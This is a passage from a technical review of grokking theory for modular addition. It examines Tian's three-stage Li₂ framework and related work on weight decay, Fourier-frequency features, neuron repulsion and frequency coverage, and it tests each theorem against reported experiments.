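In the early phase, both layers grow together from tiny weights, and waves can form before the predictions change much. Grokking suggests a different order, in which the network fits its training data first and finds the general rule later. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses this order in three stages. First, the output layer fits the data using the hidden layer's initial random features. Then each hidden neuron learns a feature on its own, and finally the neurons begin to influence one another. Tian calls this framework Li₂, and the conference version takes that name as its title (Tian, 2026).

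Tian uses the squared loss and trains on part of the table, whereas He and colleagues use cross-entropy and mostly train on the full table. Tian's hidden weights start at ordinary size, and only the output weights need to start small.

### The gradient that reaches the hidden layer

Let n be the number of training pairs and M the number of neurons. The matrix F holds the activations, with one row per pair and one column per neuron. Row m of the matrix W is the output vector $w_m$, and Y holds the one-hot answers. Tian centers each column of F and Y by subtracting its average over the training pairs, and marks the centered matrices with a tilde. The errors are $R=\tilde Y-\tilde FW$, and the loss J is half the sum of their squares. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) also writes out the weight-decay term, λ/2 times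 the sum of all squared weights in both layers.

While the hidden weights barely move, F is fixed and training W is ordinary linear regression. With weight decay, it is ridge regression, and W converges to the ridge solution. A network in this lazy regime can memorise but hardly generalise. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that a learner with fixed features that treats all residues alike needs a constant fraction of all possible examples to generalise, however large p is.

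The hidden layer learns from the gradient with respect to its activations,

$$G=-\frac{\partial J}{\partial F}=RW^\top$$

If W starts near zero, the errors at first are just $\tilde Y$, and gradient flow gives $W\approx t\,\tilde F^\top\tilde Y$ after a short time t. Multiplying the two gives the early part of Tian's Proposition 1:

$$G(t)\approx t\,\tilde Y\tilde Y^\top\tilde F$$

Multiplying by $\tilde Y\tilde Y^\top$ adds up a neuron's activations over all pairs with the same answer and subtracts an average. The gradient therefore raises the neuron's activation on a pair when the pairs sharing its answer already activate the neuron more than average.

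At the ridge solution, W has stopped changing. Solving for W and substituting it into R gives the later part of the proposition:

$$G(\infty)=\lambda\,(\tilde F\tilde F^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\tilde Y\tilde Y^\top\tilde F\,(\tilde F^\top\tilde F+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

For a single feature with activation 1 and target 1, the gradient on the activation is (1 − w)w, where w is the output weight and 1 − w is the remaining error. The output weight starts at zero.

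| Time | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, λ = 0 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| Gradient, λ = 0.01 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.25 | 0.054 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |

Decay hardly affects the initial burst of gradient. Without decay, the gradient falls to zero once the feature fits the target, and its total over all time is 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the gradient instead settles at a small constant value, which adds another 0.5 every 51 time units and so eventually contributes more than the burst.

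Without weight decay, the gradient vanishes only if the random features can reproduce the labels exactly, which generally takes at least n − 1 neurons. With fewer neurons, some error remains, and so does a gradient. Proposition 1 also assumes that the columns of $\tilde F$ are linearly independent, which requires fewer neurons than training pairs. This assumption is nearly incompatible with an exact fit, but the result does not need it, because the errors still go to zero when the columns are dependent.

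### When the ridge gradient takes the simple form

Tian's Lemma 1 reduces the ridge formula to the direction of the early gradient:

$$G(\infty)\approx\frac{\lambda}{(Mc_1+\lambda)(nc_2+\lambda)}\,\tilde Y\tilde Y^\top\tilde F$$

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the activation. For small λ the gradient is proportional to λ, so Tian describes weight decay as the learning rate of feature learning. The gradient also shrinks as the network gets wider, so an infinitely wide network would stay in the lazy regime.

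The lemma assumes Gaussian hidden weights, a wide network, and inputs of equal length that overlap about equally. Tian argues that $\tilde F\tilde F^\top$ and $\tilde F^\top\tilde F$ are then both close to multiples of the identity matrix. Because the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, this is possible only when M is n − 1. But when there are about as many random features as training pairs, those eigenvalues are far from equal, so neither matrix is close to a multiple of the identity.

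The argument can be repaired for networks much wider than $n$. In that case only $\tilde F\tilde F^\top$ approaches a multiple of the identity, but this is enough because $\tilde F(\tilde F^\top\tilde F+\lambda I)^{-1}$ equals $(\tilde F\tilde F^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}\tilde F$. The simple form therefore still holds, with a different constant.

Modular addition also violates the condition on overlaps, since some pairs share a summand and others do not. This is harmless with quadratic activation and the full table, because the shared summands change only how $\tilde F\tilde F^\top$ acts on functions of x alone or y alone, and the answer is uncorrelated with such functions. With only part of the table, the simple form is an approximation.

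### The energy each neuron climbs

In the simple form, column m of G depends only on neuron m's own activations. Theorem 1 states that the neuron's input weights then follow gradient ascent on an energy function. For the full table it is

$$\mathcal E(u,v)=\frac12\sum_{j}(z_j-\bar z)^2,\qquad z_j=\sum_{x+y\equiv j}\sigma(u[x]+v[y])$$

Here $z_j$ is the neuron's total activation over the pairs with answer $j$, and $\bar z$ is the average of these totals. A neuron has high energy if its total activation differs strongly between answers.

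A linear neuron, with σ(s) = s, cannot achieve this. Among the pairs with a given answer, every residue occurs once as x and once as y, so $z_j$ is the sum of all the input weights for every j. The energy is therefore zero everywhere, so its gradient is also zero and does not move the hidden layer.

With quadratic activation, the squared terms again contribute equally to every answer, and $z_j$ is a constant plus twice the convolution of u and v at j. Let $U_k$ and $V_k$ be the squared lengths of the frequency-k parts of u and v. For odd p, the Fourier transform turns the energy into

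$$\mathcal E=p\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}U_kV_k$$

This energy contains no phases, unlike the one for the early stage of training. The output weights have already adapted to the hidden layer, and in the wide, full-table case each output vector is proportional to the convolution of the neuron's two input vectors. The phase of the output wave is therefore the sum of the input phases, so D is zero when feature learning starts. The input phases then keep their random initial values.

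Theorem 2 lists the local maxima of the energy for any finite group when the input weights have total squared length 1. Corollary 2 applies this to modular addition and shows that, for odd p, every local maximum has a single frequency. The proof uses the inequality $U_kV_k \le (U_k+V_k)^2/4$. If $c_k=U_k+V_k$ is the share of the squared length at frequency k, the energy is at most p/4 times the sum of the squared shares, and this bound is largest when one share is 1.

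A neuron at one frequency, with u and v equally long, reaches p/4. A neuron split equally between two frequencies reaches only p/8 and is again a saddle point. Tian gives the height of the maxima as p/16 instead of p/4 because the proof drops a factor of 2 from the cross term 2uv, but this error does not affect where the maxima are.

Theorem 2 describes only where the ascent can end within one stage. It does not show that the ascent reaches a maximum, or which one. This gap looks easy to close for the full table, because the argument He and colleagues used for weights on a sphere should carry over.

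The winning frequency also follows from the energy. The frequency-k parts of u and v grow at relative rates proportional to $V_k$ and $U_k$ respectively. Integrating these equations shows that the winner has the largest starting value of $(U_k-V_k)/\log(U_k/V_k)$, an average of the two squared lengths that, for a given total, is smaller when they are less equal. A frequency with 4% of the squared length in u and 1% in v beats one with 2% in each and loses to one with 2.5% in each.

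### Free phases and real weights

Theorem 2 describes the maxima too narrowly by requiring v to be a mirror image of u, up to sign (v[y] = ±u[−y]). The energy does not depend on the phases, so any two waves with the same frequency and norm form a maximum.

The omission affects Theorem 3, which concerns whether the learned features suffice to reproduce the table. Tian proves that 2(p − 1) neurons can do so, but only with complex weights. Memorising each pair with its own neuron would take p² neurons. For real weights, Tian relies on later training to perturb the features slightly.

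The difficulty comes from neurons whose input phases are mirror images, φ and −φ. The phases always sum to zero, or to 180 degrees after a sign change, so these neurons can produce cos(ω(x + y)) but not sin(ω(x + y)), and the network needs both. Real neurons with free phases produce both from the start. Eight neurons per frequency are enough, or 4(p − 1) in total, which is also the width Morwani and colleagues assumed.

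### What fixes the length of the weights

The energy has no maximum unless the weight vector's length is limited, because doubling a quadratic neuron's input weights multiplies the energy by 16. Tian writes that weight decay imposes the unit length but gives no derivation.

Part of it does follow from the ridge solution, where decay and the error gradient cancel for every output vector. For a quadratic neuron this implies

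$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(|u|^2+|v|^2\big)=2\lambda\big(2|w|^2-|u|^2-|v|^2\big)$$

Weight decay thus pulls the squared length of a neuron's input weights towards twice that of its output weights. This holds for the exact ridge gradient, without Lemma 1. Decay does not fix the input length at 1 or at any other value shared across neurons, because output vectors differ in length and change as the features form. The unit sphere can therefore be used to find which directions are maxima, but not to predict when neurons reach them.

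Both terms on the right are proportional to λ, so weaker decay slows growth and shrinkage by the same factor. In the early phase, however, growth does not depend on λ, and decay eliminates modes that start too small.

### How many pairs keep the maxima

Theorem 4 asks whether the single-frequency maxima survive when some pairs are missing. With probability at least 1 − δ, Tian finds, they do if the training set is a random sample of size

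$$n\gtrsim p\log(p/\delta)$$

This is roughly log p examples for each answer. The threshold's share of the table falls like (log p)/p. Ignoring δ and the unspecified constant, the threshold is about 300 of 5,041 pairs for p = 71 and about 600 of 16,129 for p = 127.

The proof relies on the fact that a pure wave loses energy in proportion to any share it gives up to another frequency. Sampling noise can reverse this loss only above a fixed level, and the noise falls with more examples per answer. But the proof accounts only for the shares. Missing pairs also pull on the other frequencies in proportion to the square root of the share, and for very small shares this pull outweighs the loss. The maxima therefore move slightly away from pure waves, by a share roughly estimated to be of order p/n.

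In Tian's experiments, held-out accuracy switches from near zero to near one when the training set reaches a certain share of the table, and that share falls with p about as fast as predicted. The runs used 2,048 neurons, a learning rate of 0.0005, a decay of 0.0002 and 20 random starts, and included composite moduli and other groups.

Mohamadi and colleagues proved a stronger conclusion for a larger number of training pairs. Quadratic networks generalise from about $p^{5/3}$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors, if they fit those pairs with a large margin relative to their largest weight. Theorem 4 guarantees only that suitable maxima exist, so training may still take a neuron to a different maximum.

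### Memorising maxima and the learning rate

Theorem 5 gives an extreme example of such other maxima. Suppose all training pairs have the same answer and some occur more often than others. With quadratic activation, the best neuron responds only to the most frequent pair. With ReLU, it spreads its weights over all the pairs in proportion to their frequency. The outcome depends on whether σ′(s)/s falls as s grows, as it does for ReLU but not for s².

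Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to the energy in Theorem 1. If every training pair has the same answer, subtracting the average makes both $\tilde Y$ and the energy zero. The proof works for the energy without this subtraction.

Leaving out pairs at random is closer to practice, and it also favours neurons that do not generalise. Consider a quadratic neuron that responds only to one summand, x = 5. On the full table its energy is zero, because x = 5 occurs once with every answer. If only a fraction ρ of the pairs is available, x = 5 occurs with some answers and not others, and the neuron's energy is about pρ(1 − ρ)/2. A single-frequency neuron has energy of about pρ²/4. At ρ = 0.2, the neuron that responds to x = 5 has eight times as much energy as the single-frequency neuron, and it has more energy until ρ reaches two thirds.

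This fits what Tian found for p = 127 with 20% of the table, or 3,225 pairs. With Adam at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the network learned Fourier features of low energy. At 0.005 it learned features of much higher energy that did not generalise. Across 15 random starts with p = 23, 71 and 127, small learning rates led to generalising solutions more often than larger ones when the amount of data was near the critical level.

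Tian's explanation is that small steps keep a neuron near a lower, generalising maximum, while large steps carry it to a higher one. This is plausible, but a theorem about gradient flow cannot cover the effect of step size. These runs also show how loose Theorem 4 is, since 3,225 pairs, about five times p log p, still did not guarantee generalisation.

In this kind of memorisation, the hidden neurons themselves have learned features that fit only the training pairs. Tian distinguishes it from memorisation in the first stage, when the output layer memorises the pairs using hidden features that are still random. Further training can undo that earlier memorisation.

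### Tests with and without decay

Tian's main test used p = 71, 2,048 neurons and 40% of the pairs, with 15 random starts. The network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero decay. The output weights changed most at first and the hidden weights later, as the framework predicts. Around epoch 100, the gradient reaching the hidden layer was larger with decay than without.

In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, Xu (2026) repeated the experiment with a quadratic activation and Adam. The networks fitted all training pairs by epoch 25. Held-out accuracy passed 50% at a median of epoch 102 with decay, but did not pass 50% within 400 epochs without decay.

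If the decay λ acts as the learning rate of feature learning, the time to generalise should be proportional to 1/λ. Xu varied the decay, and the last row of the table below is extrapolated from the result at λ = 0.0002. The measurement at the weakest decay comes from a single run, and the other measured entries are medians of five runs.

| λ | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
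| Epoch at 50% held-out accuracy | 1,094 | 312 | 174 | 101 | 102 |
| Expected from 1/λ | 2,020 | 404 | 202 | 101 | 40 |

Xu considers the scaling confirmed. When decay is weak, the times fall as it increases, but by less than predicted, and they stop falling once decay exceeds 0.0002. Adam may be part of the reason, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so halving the gradient does not necessarily halve the speed.

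The early formula also predicts that starting the output weights at zero should help, because random ones initially add a noise term to G. In Tian's runs with p = 41, 89 and 127, quadratic activation and 1,024 neurons, starting at zero made networks generalise sooner, especially when data were scarce. In ReLU networks with additional hidden layers, the speed-up was as large as tenfold, from about 1,000 epochs to 100.

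This result supports the early formula but weakens Tian's claim that memorisation must come before feature learning. The useful gradient appears as soon as the output weights start to grow, well before they fit the data. Tian therefore treats weight decay as sufficient but not necessary for feature learning. Gromov's network grokked without weight decay, but it had a large initial learning rate, and Tian suggests that its hidden layer learned enough early in training.

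Tian also trained networks of 256 neurons in which the exact ridge solution replaced the trained output layer at every step. These networks still generalised, sooner than ordinary networks for p = 41, 89 and 127 and later for p = 23. So the gradient at the ridge solution can drive feature learning by itself. These runs do not test how that gradient depends on λ, because 256 random features are too few to fit 80% of the addition table for any of these values of p.

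### From one stage to the next

The first stage leads to the second only if the output layer settles before the hidden features move much. Tian does not analyse how long the transitions take. The test with p = 71 has almost as many training pairs (2,016) as neurons (2,048), so some eigenvalues of $\tilde F^\top\tilde F$ are probably close to zero. The corresponding parts of the output layer take a time of order 1/λ to settle, which is as long as feature learning takes.

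Lemma 1 is also least reliable in this case. Tian reports that both matrices stay diagonal with at most 8% error throughout training, and Xu measured less than 4% for $\tilde F^\top\tilde F$. The size of these figures suggests that they are averages over single entries. If so, the inverse matrix in the ridge formula can be far from diagonal even when the reported error is small. Each row has 2,047 off-diagonal entries, and at 4% each, the square root of their summed squares is 1.8 times the diagonal entry. According to Xu, ReLU networks are far from the assumed form even before training starts.

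Some neurons also come to resemble each other, which is not visible in averages. Xu followed the 200 most similar of about two million pairs of neurons in five runs. Their median similarity, where 1 means proportional activations, was 0.22 at epoch 100, when held-out accuracy was rising, and 0.64 at epoch 300. It is therefore more reasonable to treat every neuron as independent while the features are forming than afterward.

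## How neurons come to cover all the frequencies

A neuron that has settled on a single frequency cannot add by itself. Its quadratic activation is never negative and only scales a fixed output wave, so the neuron gives its highest score to the same answer for every x and y. The network can add only because its neurons differ in frequency and phase, and the convergence results for single neurons do not show that they will differ in the way addition requires.

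### The majority vote

The scores of the idealised network described earlier, with their false peaks at 2x and 2y, come from Proposition 4.2 of He and colleagues, which treats the network as a majority vote. Take a neuron with a shared input vector, frequency k and D = 0, and write ω = 2πk/p. Up to a constant factor, its score for answer j is

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\Big)\Big[\cos(\omega(x+y-j))+2\cos(\omega j+2\varphi)+\cos(\omega(x+y+j)+4\varphi)\Big]$$

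The first cosine in the bracket is the useful term. The other two cancel over a group of equally strong neurons if the complex numbers $e^{2i\varphi}$ add up to zero and so do the numbers $e^{4i\varphi}$. Three neurons are enough, with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. (The preprint's definition puts the sum inside the exponential, which can never give zero, but the proof uses the correct condition.)

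The factor in front of the bracket does not depend on φ, so balancing the phases does not remove it, and it weakens the vote for some pairs of summands. For 17 + 9 modulo 23, where the summands differ by 8, neurons at frequency 3 vote with 98% of their full strength and neurons at frequency 10 with 0.5%. Every frequency has some differences for which its vote is very weak, and these differences vary from one frequency to the next.

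A balanced group of neurons all at frequency 1 would still give the correct answer the highest score for every pair, but for 0 + 11 its lead over the neighbouring answers would be tiny. Spreading the same neurons evenly across all 11 frequencies makes the smallest lead about 1,500 times as large.

The squared cosine also produces the false peaks. It equals one half plus half of cos(ω(x − y)), and

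$$\cos(\omega(x-y))\cos(\omega(x+y-j))=\tfrac12\cos(\omega(2x-j))+\tfrac12\cos(\omega(2y-j))$$

Adding up all the frequencies turns each of these waves into a spike, because the sum of cos(2πkz/p) over k from 1 to (p − 1)/2 is (p − 1)/2 when z = 0 and −1/2 otherwise. With N neurons at each frequency, all of strength a = α²β, this gives the earlier scores multiplied by aN/2:

$$f(x,y)[j]=\frac{aN}{2}\Big[-1+\frac p2\,\mathbb 1(j=x+y)+\frac p4\,\mathbb 1(j=2x)+\frac p4\,\mathbb 1(j=2y)\Big]$$

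where the symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For two different summands, the correct answer leads by aNp/8. With 512 neurons and p = 23, a strength of a = 0.06 is enough to give it a probability above 99%. Input waves of magnitude 0.44 and output waves of magnitude 0.31 provide this.

He and colleagues tested how much coverage matters by constructing networks of 128 neurons, all of the same strength, with different numbers of frequencies:

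| Frequencies used | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.64 | 0.60 | 0.029 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

They also kept all the frequencies and confined the phases to part of the circle. With an arc of 72 degrees, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 of a uniform guess. With an arc of 144 degrees, it was 0.002. But an arc of 216 degrees gave a lower loss than one of 288 degrees, about 10⁻⁹ against 4 × 10⁻⁷. The formula explains this. Adding 180 degrees to φ reverses the sign of the input weights, which doesn't change the output of a quadratic activation, so an arc of 180 degrees balances the phases as well as the full circle does. The 216-degree arc comes closer to this balance than the 288-degree arc does.

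### Coverage by chance

If each neuron ends up at a random frequency, independently of the others, a wide enough network will cover all the frequencies by chance. The coupon-collector rule gives the average width needed. For p = 23, there are 11 frequencies. When only one is missing, a new neuron lands on it with probability 1/11, so covering it takes 11 more neurons on average. When two are missing, covering either one takes 11/2 on average, and so on. The total is 11 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11), or about 33 neurons.

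| Modulus p | 23 | 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 11 | 56 |
| Neurons needed on average | 33 | 258 |
| Neurons needed for a 99% chance | 74 | 479 |

With 512 neurons and p = 23, the probability of missing any frequency is below 10⁻²⁰.

In their work on groups, He and colleagues prove that neurons do acquire their frequencies in this way, under the same conditions as their convergence theorem on the sphere. For modular addition with odd p, their Theorem 5.1 shows that a neuron is equally likely to end with any of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, and that its phases are uniform on the circle and independent of its frequency. This follows from symmetry. Exchanging two frequencies in all three weight vectors changes neither the energy function nor the distribution of the starting weights, so a neuron is equally likely to end with either frequency. Rotating the phase of u by one angle, that of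 v by another and that of w by their sum also leaves both the function and the distribution unchanged. In an experiment with 1,024 neurons on a task equivalent to addition modulo 15, all seven frequencies occurred almost equally often.

The second half of Theorem 5.3 is a similar result about phases, for a shared input vector. He et al. let the number of neurons go to infinity and draw all initial phases uniformly and independently. Under the simplified equations, the input phases are again uniform at the end, and each output phase is twice the input phase. This result cannot explain how neurons come to cover all the frequencies, because it assumes that each neuron starts with a random frequency.

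Neurons that align too slowly for the early phase of training do not make the spread of phases less even. How fast a neuron aligns depends on its misalignment D, not on where its phases lie on the circle, so the phases of the fast neurons are spread as evenly as those of the slow ones.

Balancing the phases takes more neurons than covering every frequency. Random phases cancel only approximately, and the remainder grows as the square root of the number of neurons, while the correct answer's lead grows linearly. A rough estimate for p = 23 puts the lead at more than seven times the typical remainder with 512 neurons, but only about twice the remainder with 33. A network of 33 neurons with random phases would get many pairs wrong even with three neurons at every frequency.

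The phases in the trained 512-neuron network are also consistent with chance. He et al. found that the averages of the cosines and sines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ within a frequency group were all close to zero. For 46 random phases, the combined magnitude of the cosine and sine averages would typically be about 0.15, so these plots don't clearly show that training actively balances the phases.

With separate input vectors, independent phases remove the false peaks too. The term that produces the peak at 2x depends on the difference between the neuron's two input phases. This difference is zero when the summands share a vector, but independent phases spread it around the circle, so the term averages out across neurons. The correct answer's lead is then aNp/4, twice as large as with a shared vector. He and colleagues give the formula with false peaks for their group network, which conflicts with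 the independent phases they report for it.

A network can be accurate without covering every frequency. Theorem 4.5 of He and colleagues, which describes how the scores grow once the directions are fixed, requires a width of order log(p³/δ) for success with probability 1 − δ, up to a factor that depends on the margin. For modular addition this factor should not grow with p. For very large p, such a network has fewer neurons than frequencies, but it still works because a modest random selection of frequencies is enough to distinguish all the answers. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used only five of its 56 frequencies. Its neurons did not settle on frequencies independently, because they all took input from the same trained table of number vectors, and this may be why so few frequencies survived.

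The weakest part of the explanation by chance is its assumption that all neurons are equally strong. In a quadratic network without a constraint on length, the best-aligned neurons outgrow the rest. If 26 of 512 neurons come to dominate the output, they will miss about one of the 11 frequencies on average, and the remaining neurons would have to supply it.

### Repulsion and missing frequencies

Neurons influence one another through the network's remaining errors. Tian analyses this influence for the squared loss in the third stage of the framework. It comes from the matrix $B=(\tilde F^\top\tilde F+\lambda I)^{-1}$ in the ridge gradient. B mixes the activations of different neurons, but the simple form of the gradient treats it as a multiple of the identity.

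Suppose there are two neurons whose centred activations $\tilde f_1$ and $\tilde f_2$ have length 1 and inner product 0.8, and let λ be negligible. Up to a factor, the first column of $\tilde FB$ is then $\tilde f_1-0.8\tilde f_2$. This is the part of $\tilde f_1$ orthogonal to $\tilde f_2$, and only this part enters the first neuron's gradient. Tian's Theorem 6 extends the calculation to any number of neurons. In each neuron's column, the activations of similar neurons have a negative sign and those of dissimilar neurons a positive sign. The similarity of two neurons is measured after subtracting the part of their activations accounted for by all the other neurons.

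For quadratic neurons on the full table, this repulsion can spread phases but not frequencies. The centred activations of two neurons at different frequencies have inner product zero, so the neurons don't repel each other. At a single frequency, the activations are combinations of eight basic patterns: the cosine and sine of 2ωx, of 2ωy, of ω(x + y) and of ω(x − y), so up to eight neurons can have entirely distinct activations.

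In a wide network, the neurons cannot all move apart. With p = 71 and 2,048 neurons, about 58 neurons share each frequency, and some of them must resemble each other. This is probably why the most similar pairs in Xu's runs grew more alike during training despite the repulsion. Theorem 6 gives only the direction of a force at one moment, so it does not imply that similar neurons end up apart.

Tian's Theorem 7 states that if the hidden layer has learned only some of the frequencies, the gradient changes so that the energy function has local maxima only at the others. In modular addition, the correct answers are a sum of waves in x + y − j, one for each frequency. Once the network has enough neurons at frequency k, the output layer can fit that wave and remove it from the errors. For example, if p = 23 and the network has learned frequencies 1 to 10, the energy changes from $p\sum_k U_kV_k$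 to $pU_{11}V_{11}$, and a neuron can gain energy only by growing at frequency 11.

However, training cannot amplify frequency 11 in a neuron whose input weights contain none of it. To learn the missing frequency, the network needs some neurons that have not yet settled on a frequency or that retain traces of it.

This argument relies on the squared loss splitting into a separate part for each frequency. The cross-entropy loss does not split this way because the softmax combines all the scores before the errors reach the weights. Theorem 7 therefore does not apply to the 512-neuron network that He and colleagues trained, although a missing frequency probably has a similar effect there.

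The choice of optimiser can also encourage coverage. Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, factors the gradient matrix as $UDV^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the strengths of the gradient's independent directions. It then uses $UV^\top$ for the update, which gives all directions equal strength. If the gradient pushes 40 neurons along one direction and a single neuron along a perpendicular one, all equally hard, Muon divides the push on each of the 40 by about 6.3 (the square root of 40) and leaves the push on the single neuron unchanged. Tian shows in Lemma 2 that Muon still increases the neurons' total energy and stops only where the ordinary gradient is zero.

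Theorem 8 estimates, in a simplified model, how many fewer neurons are needed with Muon. Each neuron has L possible features, and the amount of feature l, written $\alpha_l$, grows at a rate proportional to $\mu_l\alpha_l^2$, where $\mu_l$ is a fixed speed for that feature. As in the early phase, the features grow faster than exponentially and one outgrows the rest. The starting amounts follow a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability of a value below x is $\exp(-x^{-a})$. Then the probability that feature l outgrows the rest is exactly proportional to $\mu_l^a$.

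If independent neurons need $T_0$ attempts on average to find every feature, Muon needs

$$T_a=2^{-a}\,T_0+(1-2^{-a})\,L$$

With 11 equally fast features, $T_0$ is 33, the coupon-collector number. Muon then needs about 17 neurons for a = 2 and 12 for a = 5. Tian's printed lower bound on $T_0$ gives only 11 here, apparently because its coupon-collector term lacks a factor of L.

The model differs from a real network in two ways. In the model, Muon trains the neurons one after another rather than together, and the starting weights have heavy tails, which ordinary starting weights do not. Tian does report that Muon helps in experiments with few hidden neurons, where chance alone is least likely to cover all the frequencies.

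### One frequency at a time

If the starting weights are extremely small, a network may acquire its frequencies in sequence. *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes this as a procedure with two alternating steps, for the squared loss and gradient flow. At first all neurons are dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron climbs a utility function, the average over all inputs of the inner product between the neuron's output and the current error:

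$$\mathcal U_i(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\langle f_i(\,\cdot\,;\theta),\,r\rangle\big],\qquad r=\text{target}-\text{output of the active neurons}$$

When a dormant neuron's weight vector reaches length 1, the neuron becomes active. The active neurons then minimise the loss together while the dormant ones stay fixed. This changes the error r, and therefore the utility of the remaining dormant neurons, and the procedure repeats. The resulting loss curve has long plateaus separated by sudden drops.

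For modular addition, *Alternating Gradient Flows* uses quadratic neurons with separate input vectors and a more general encoding of the numbers. A fixed list of p values with average zero, called the template, represents 0, and the template shifted cyclically by a places represents a. Given a and b, the network must output the template shifted by a + b. A single spike with its average subtracted gives the special case of centered one-hot vectors.

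Let $\hat t_k$ be the template's Fourier coefficient at frequency k. For odd p, the utility of a neuron at the start is

$$\mathcal U=\frac{4}{p^3}\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}|\hat t_k|^3\,|\hat u_k|\,|\hat v_k|\,|\hat w_k|\cos D_k$$

where $D_k$ now also subtracts the phase of the template. This is the energy function of the early phase with a weight of $|\hat t_k|^3$ on each frequency. Theorem 5.1 of *Alternating Gradient Flows* shows that the highest utility belongs to neurons that lie entirely at the template's strongest frequency with aligned phases.

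Theorem 5.2 covers the other step, showing that a group of active neurons at frequency k can lower the loss by at most $|\hat t_k|^2/p$ and that six neurons with suitable phases achieve this. These six neurons reproduce the template's wave at that frequency exactly, without false peaks, so the frequency no longer contributes to the utility. For the remaining neurons, utility is then highest at the second-strongest frequency. Tian's Theorem 7 describes the same removal of learned frequencies, starting from the ridge solution. Using six neurons for each of about p/2 frequencies also explains the width of 3p that *Alternating Gradient Flows* assumes.

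The main test used p = 20, 18 neurons and a template made of three cosines, with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The theory predicts these plateaus:

| Frequencies learned | none | 1 | 1 and 3 | 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 6.56 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 0 |

Gradient descent learned the three frequencies in this order and stayed close to a numerical run of the two-step procedure from the same starting weights. At the end of training, the neurons were grouped by frequency, with different phases within each group.

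The proofs cover only part of the sequence. Theorem 5.2 assumes that a group of neurons becomes active at the same moment, although the procedure activates one at a time. It gives the lowest loss that the group can reach but does not show that gradient flow reaches it. The formula for the waiting times is only a lower bound, because it assumes that dormant neurons align instantly. In this network a neuron's direction and size change at comparable relative rates, so alignment takes a noticeable share of the waiting time. *Alternating Gradient Flows* proves that the procedure matches gradient flow as the starting weights shrink to zero, but only for diagonal linear networks, a much simpler model. For modular addition, the match remains a conjecture supported by simulations.

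Every frequency in the template has its own local maxima of the utility, just as in the results on the sphere. Theorem 5.1 incorrectly states that the local maxima are only at the strongest frequency, which would imply that almost every neuron aligns with it. If a neuron that lies entirely at a weaker frequency of the template shifts a small share δ² of its squared length to the strongest frequency, it loses utility in proportion to δ² and gains only in proportion to δ³.

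The predicted order can still hold because neurons at different frequencies grow at different rates. In the run with p = 20, an aligned neuron at frequency 1 grows eight times as fast as an equally large one at frequency 3, and 64 times as fast as one at frequency 5. Some neurons may start with so little of frequency 1 that they settle on another frequency, but they are very unlikely to become active first.

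A one-hot input contains every frequency in equal amounts, so all the weights $|\hat t_k|^3$ are the same, and each frequency lowers the loss by the same amount. For p = 23, the loss would fall from 0.48 in eleven steps of 0.043. Only the random starting weights determine the order in which the network learns the frequencies. In a wide network, the fastest neurons at different frequencies may become active so close together in time that no separate steps are visible.

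### Infinitely many neurons

Mean-field analyses replace the list of neurons with a probability distribution over their weights, which is exact in the limit of infinite width. Each neuron then changes in response to the errors of the whole population, which no single neuron affects. He and colleagues discuss two such analyses of modular addition. In an earlier paper, *Composing Global Optimizers to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (2024), Tian studies a modified squared loss in terms of Fourier modes and derives equations for the population heuristically. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, make this approach rigorous by formulating it as a gradient flow on distributions, but they require the distribution to have a geometric symmetry. He and colleagues point out that neither analysis explains alignment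 and competition in individual neurons of a finite network.

This kind of symmetry arises without any special requirement if the network trains on the full table and the starting weights within each layer are drawn independently from the same distribution. Adding c to every left summand, d to every right summand and c + d to every answer leaves both the addition table and the distribution of the starting weights unchanged. The errors of an infinitely wide network therefore have the same symmetry, and every update preserves it. If the two summands have separate input vectors, the score of answer j can then depend only on j − x − y.

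If p is prime, multiplying every residue by the same nonzero number also preserves the table, and the right multiplier can turn any frequency into any other. Together, the two symmetries force all the wrong answers to have the same score throughout training and every frequency to contribute equally to the correct answer's score. With a shared input vector, where c must equal d, the symmetry still balances the phases and the frequencies but allows the false peaks at 2x and 2y.

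This argument does not depend on the activation, the loss or the size of the starting weights. It also holds for AdamW, which treats all residues alike. But it describes only the population of neurons, and would hold even if every neuron remained a mixture of frequencies. For composite p it guarantees less, because multiplication cannot turn frequency 3 into frequency 1 when p = 15. Equal coverage then depends on the simplified loss, under which all frequencies are interchangeable.

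In a finite network, some frequencies start with more or better-aligned neurons than others. This breaks the symmetry slightly, and faster-than-exponential growth enlarges the differences. The outcome depends on which of two limits the network is closer to. At a fixed initialisation scale, adding neurons evens out the frequencies, and they grow together. At a fixed width, shrinking the starting weights gives small differences more time to grow, and the frequencies appear one by one. The network with 46 neurons per frequency, where no frequency visibly dominates, resembles the first case. The run with 18 neurons belongs to the second, and its template's frequencies differ in strength, which also helps them appear separately.

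## ReLU neurons, added harmonics and a counterexample

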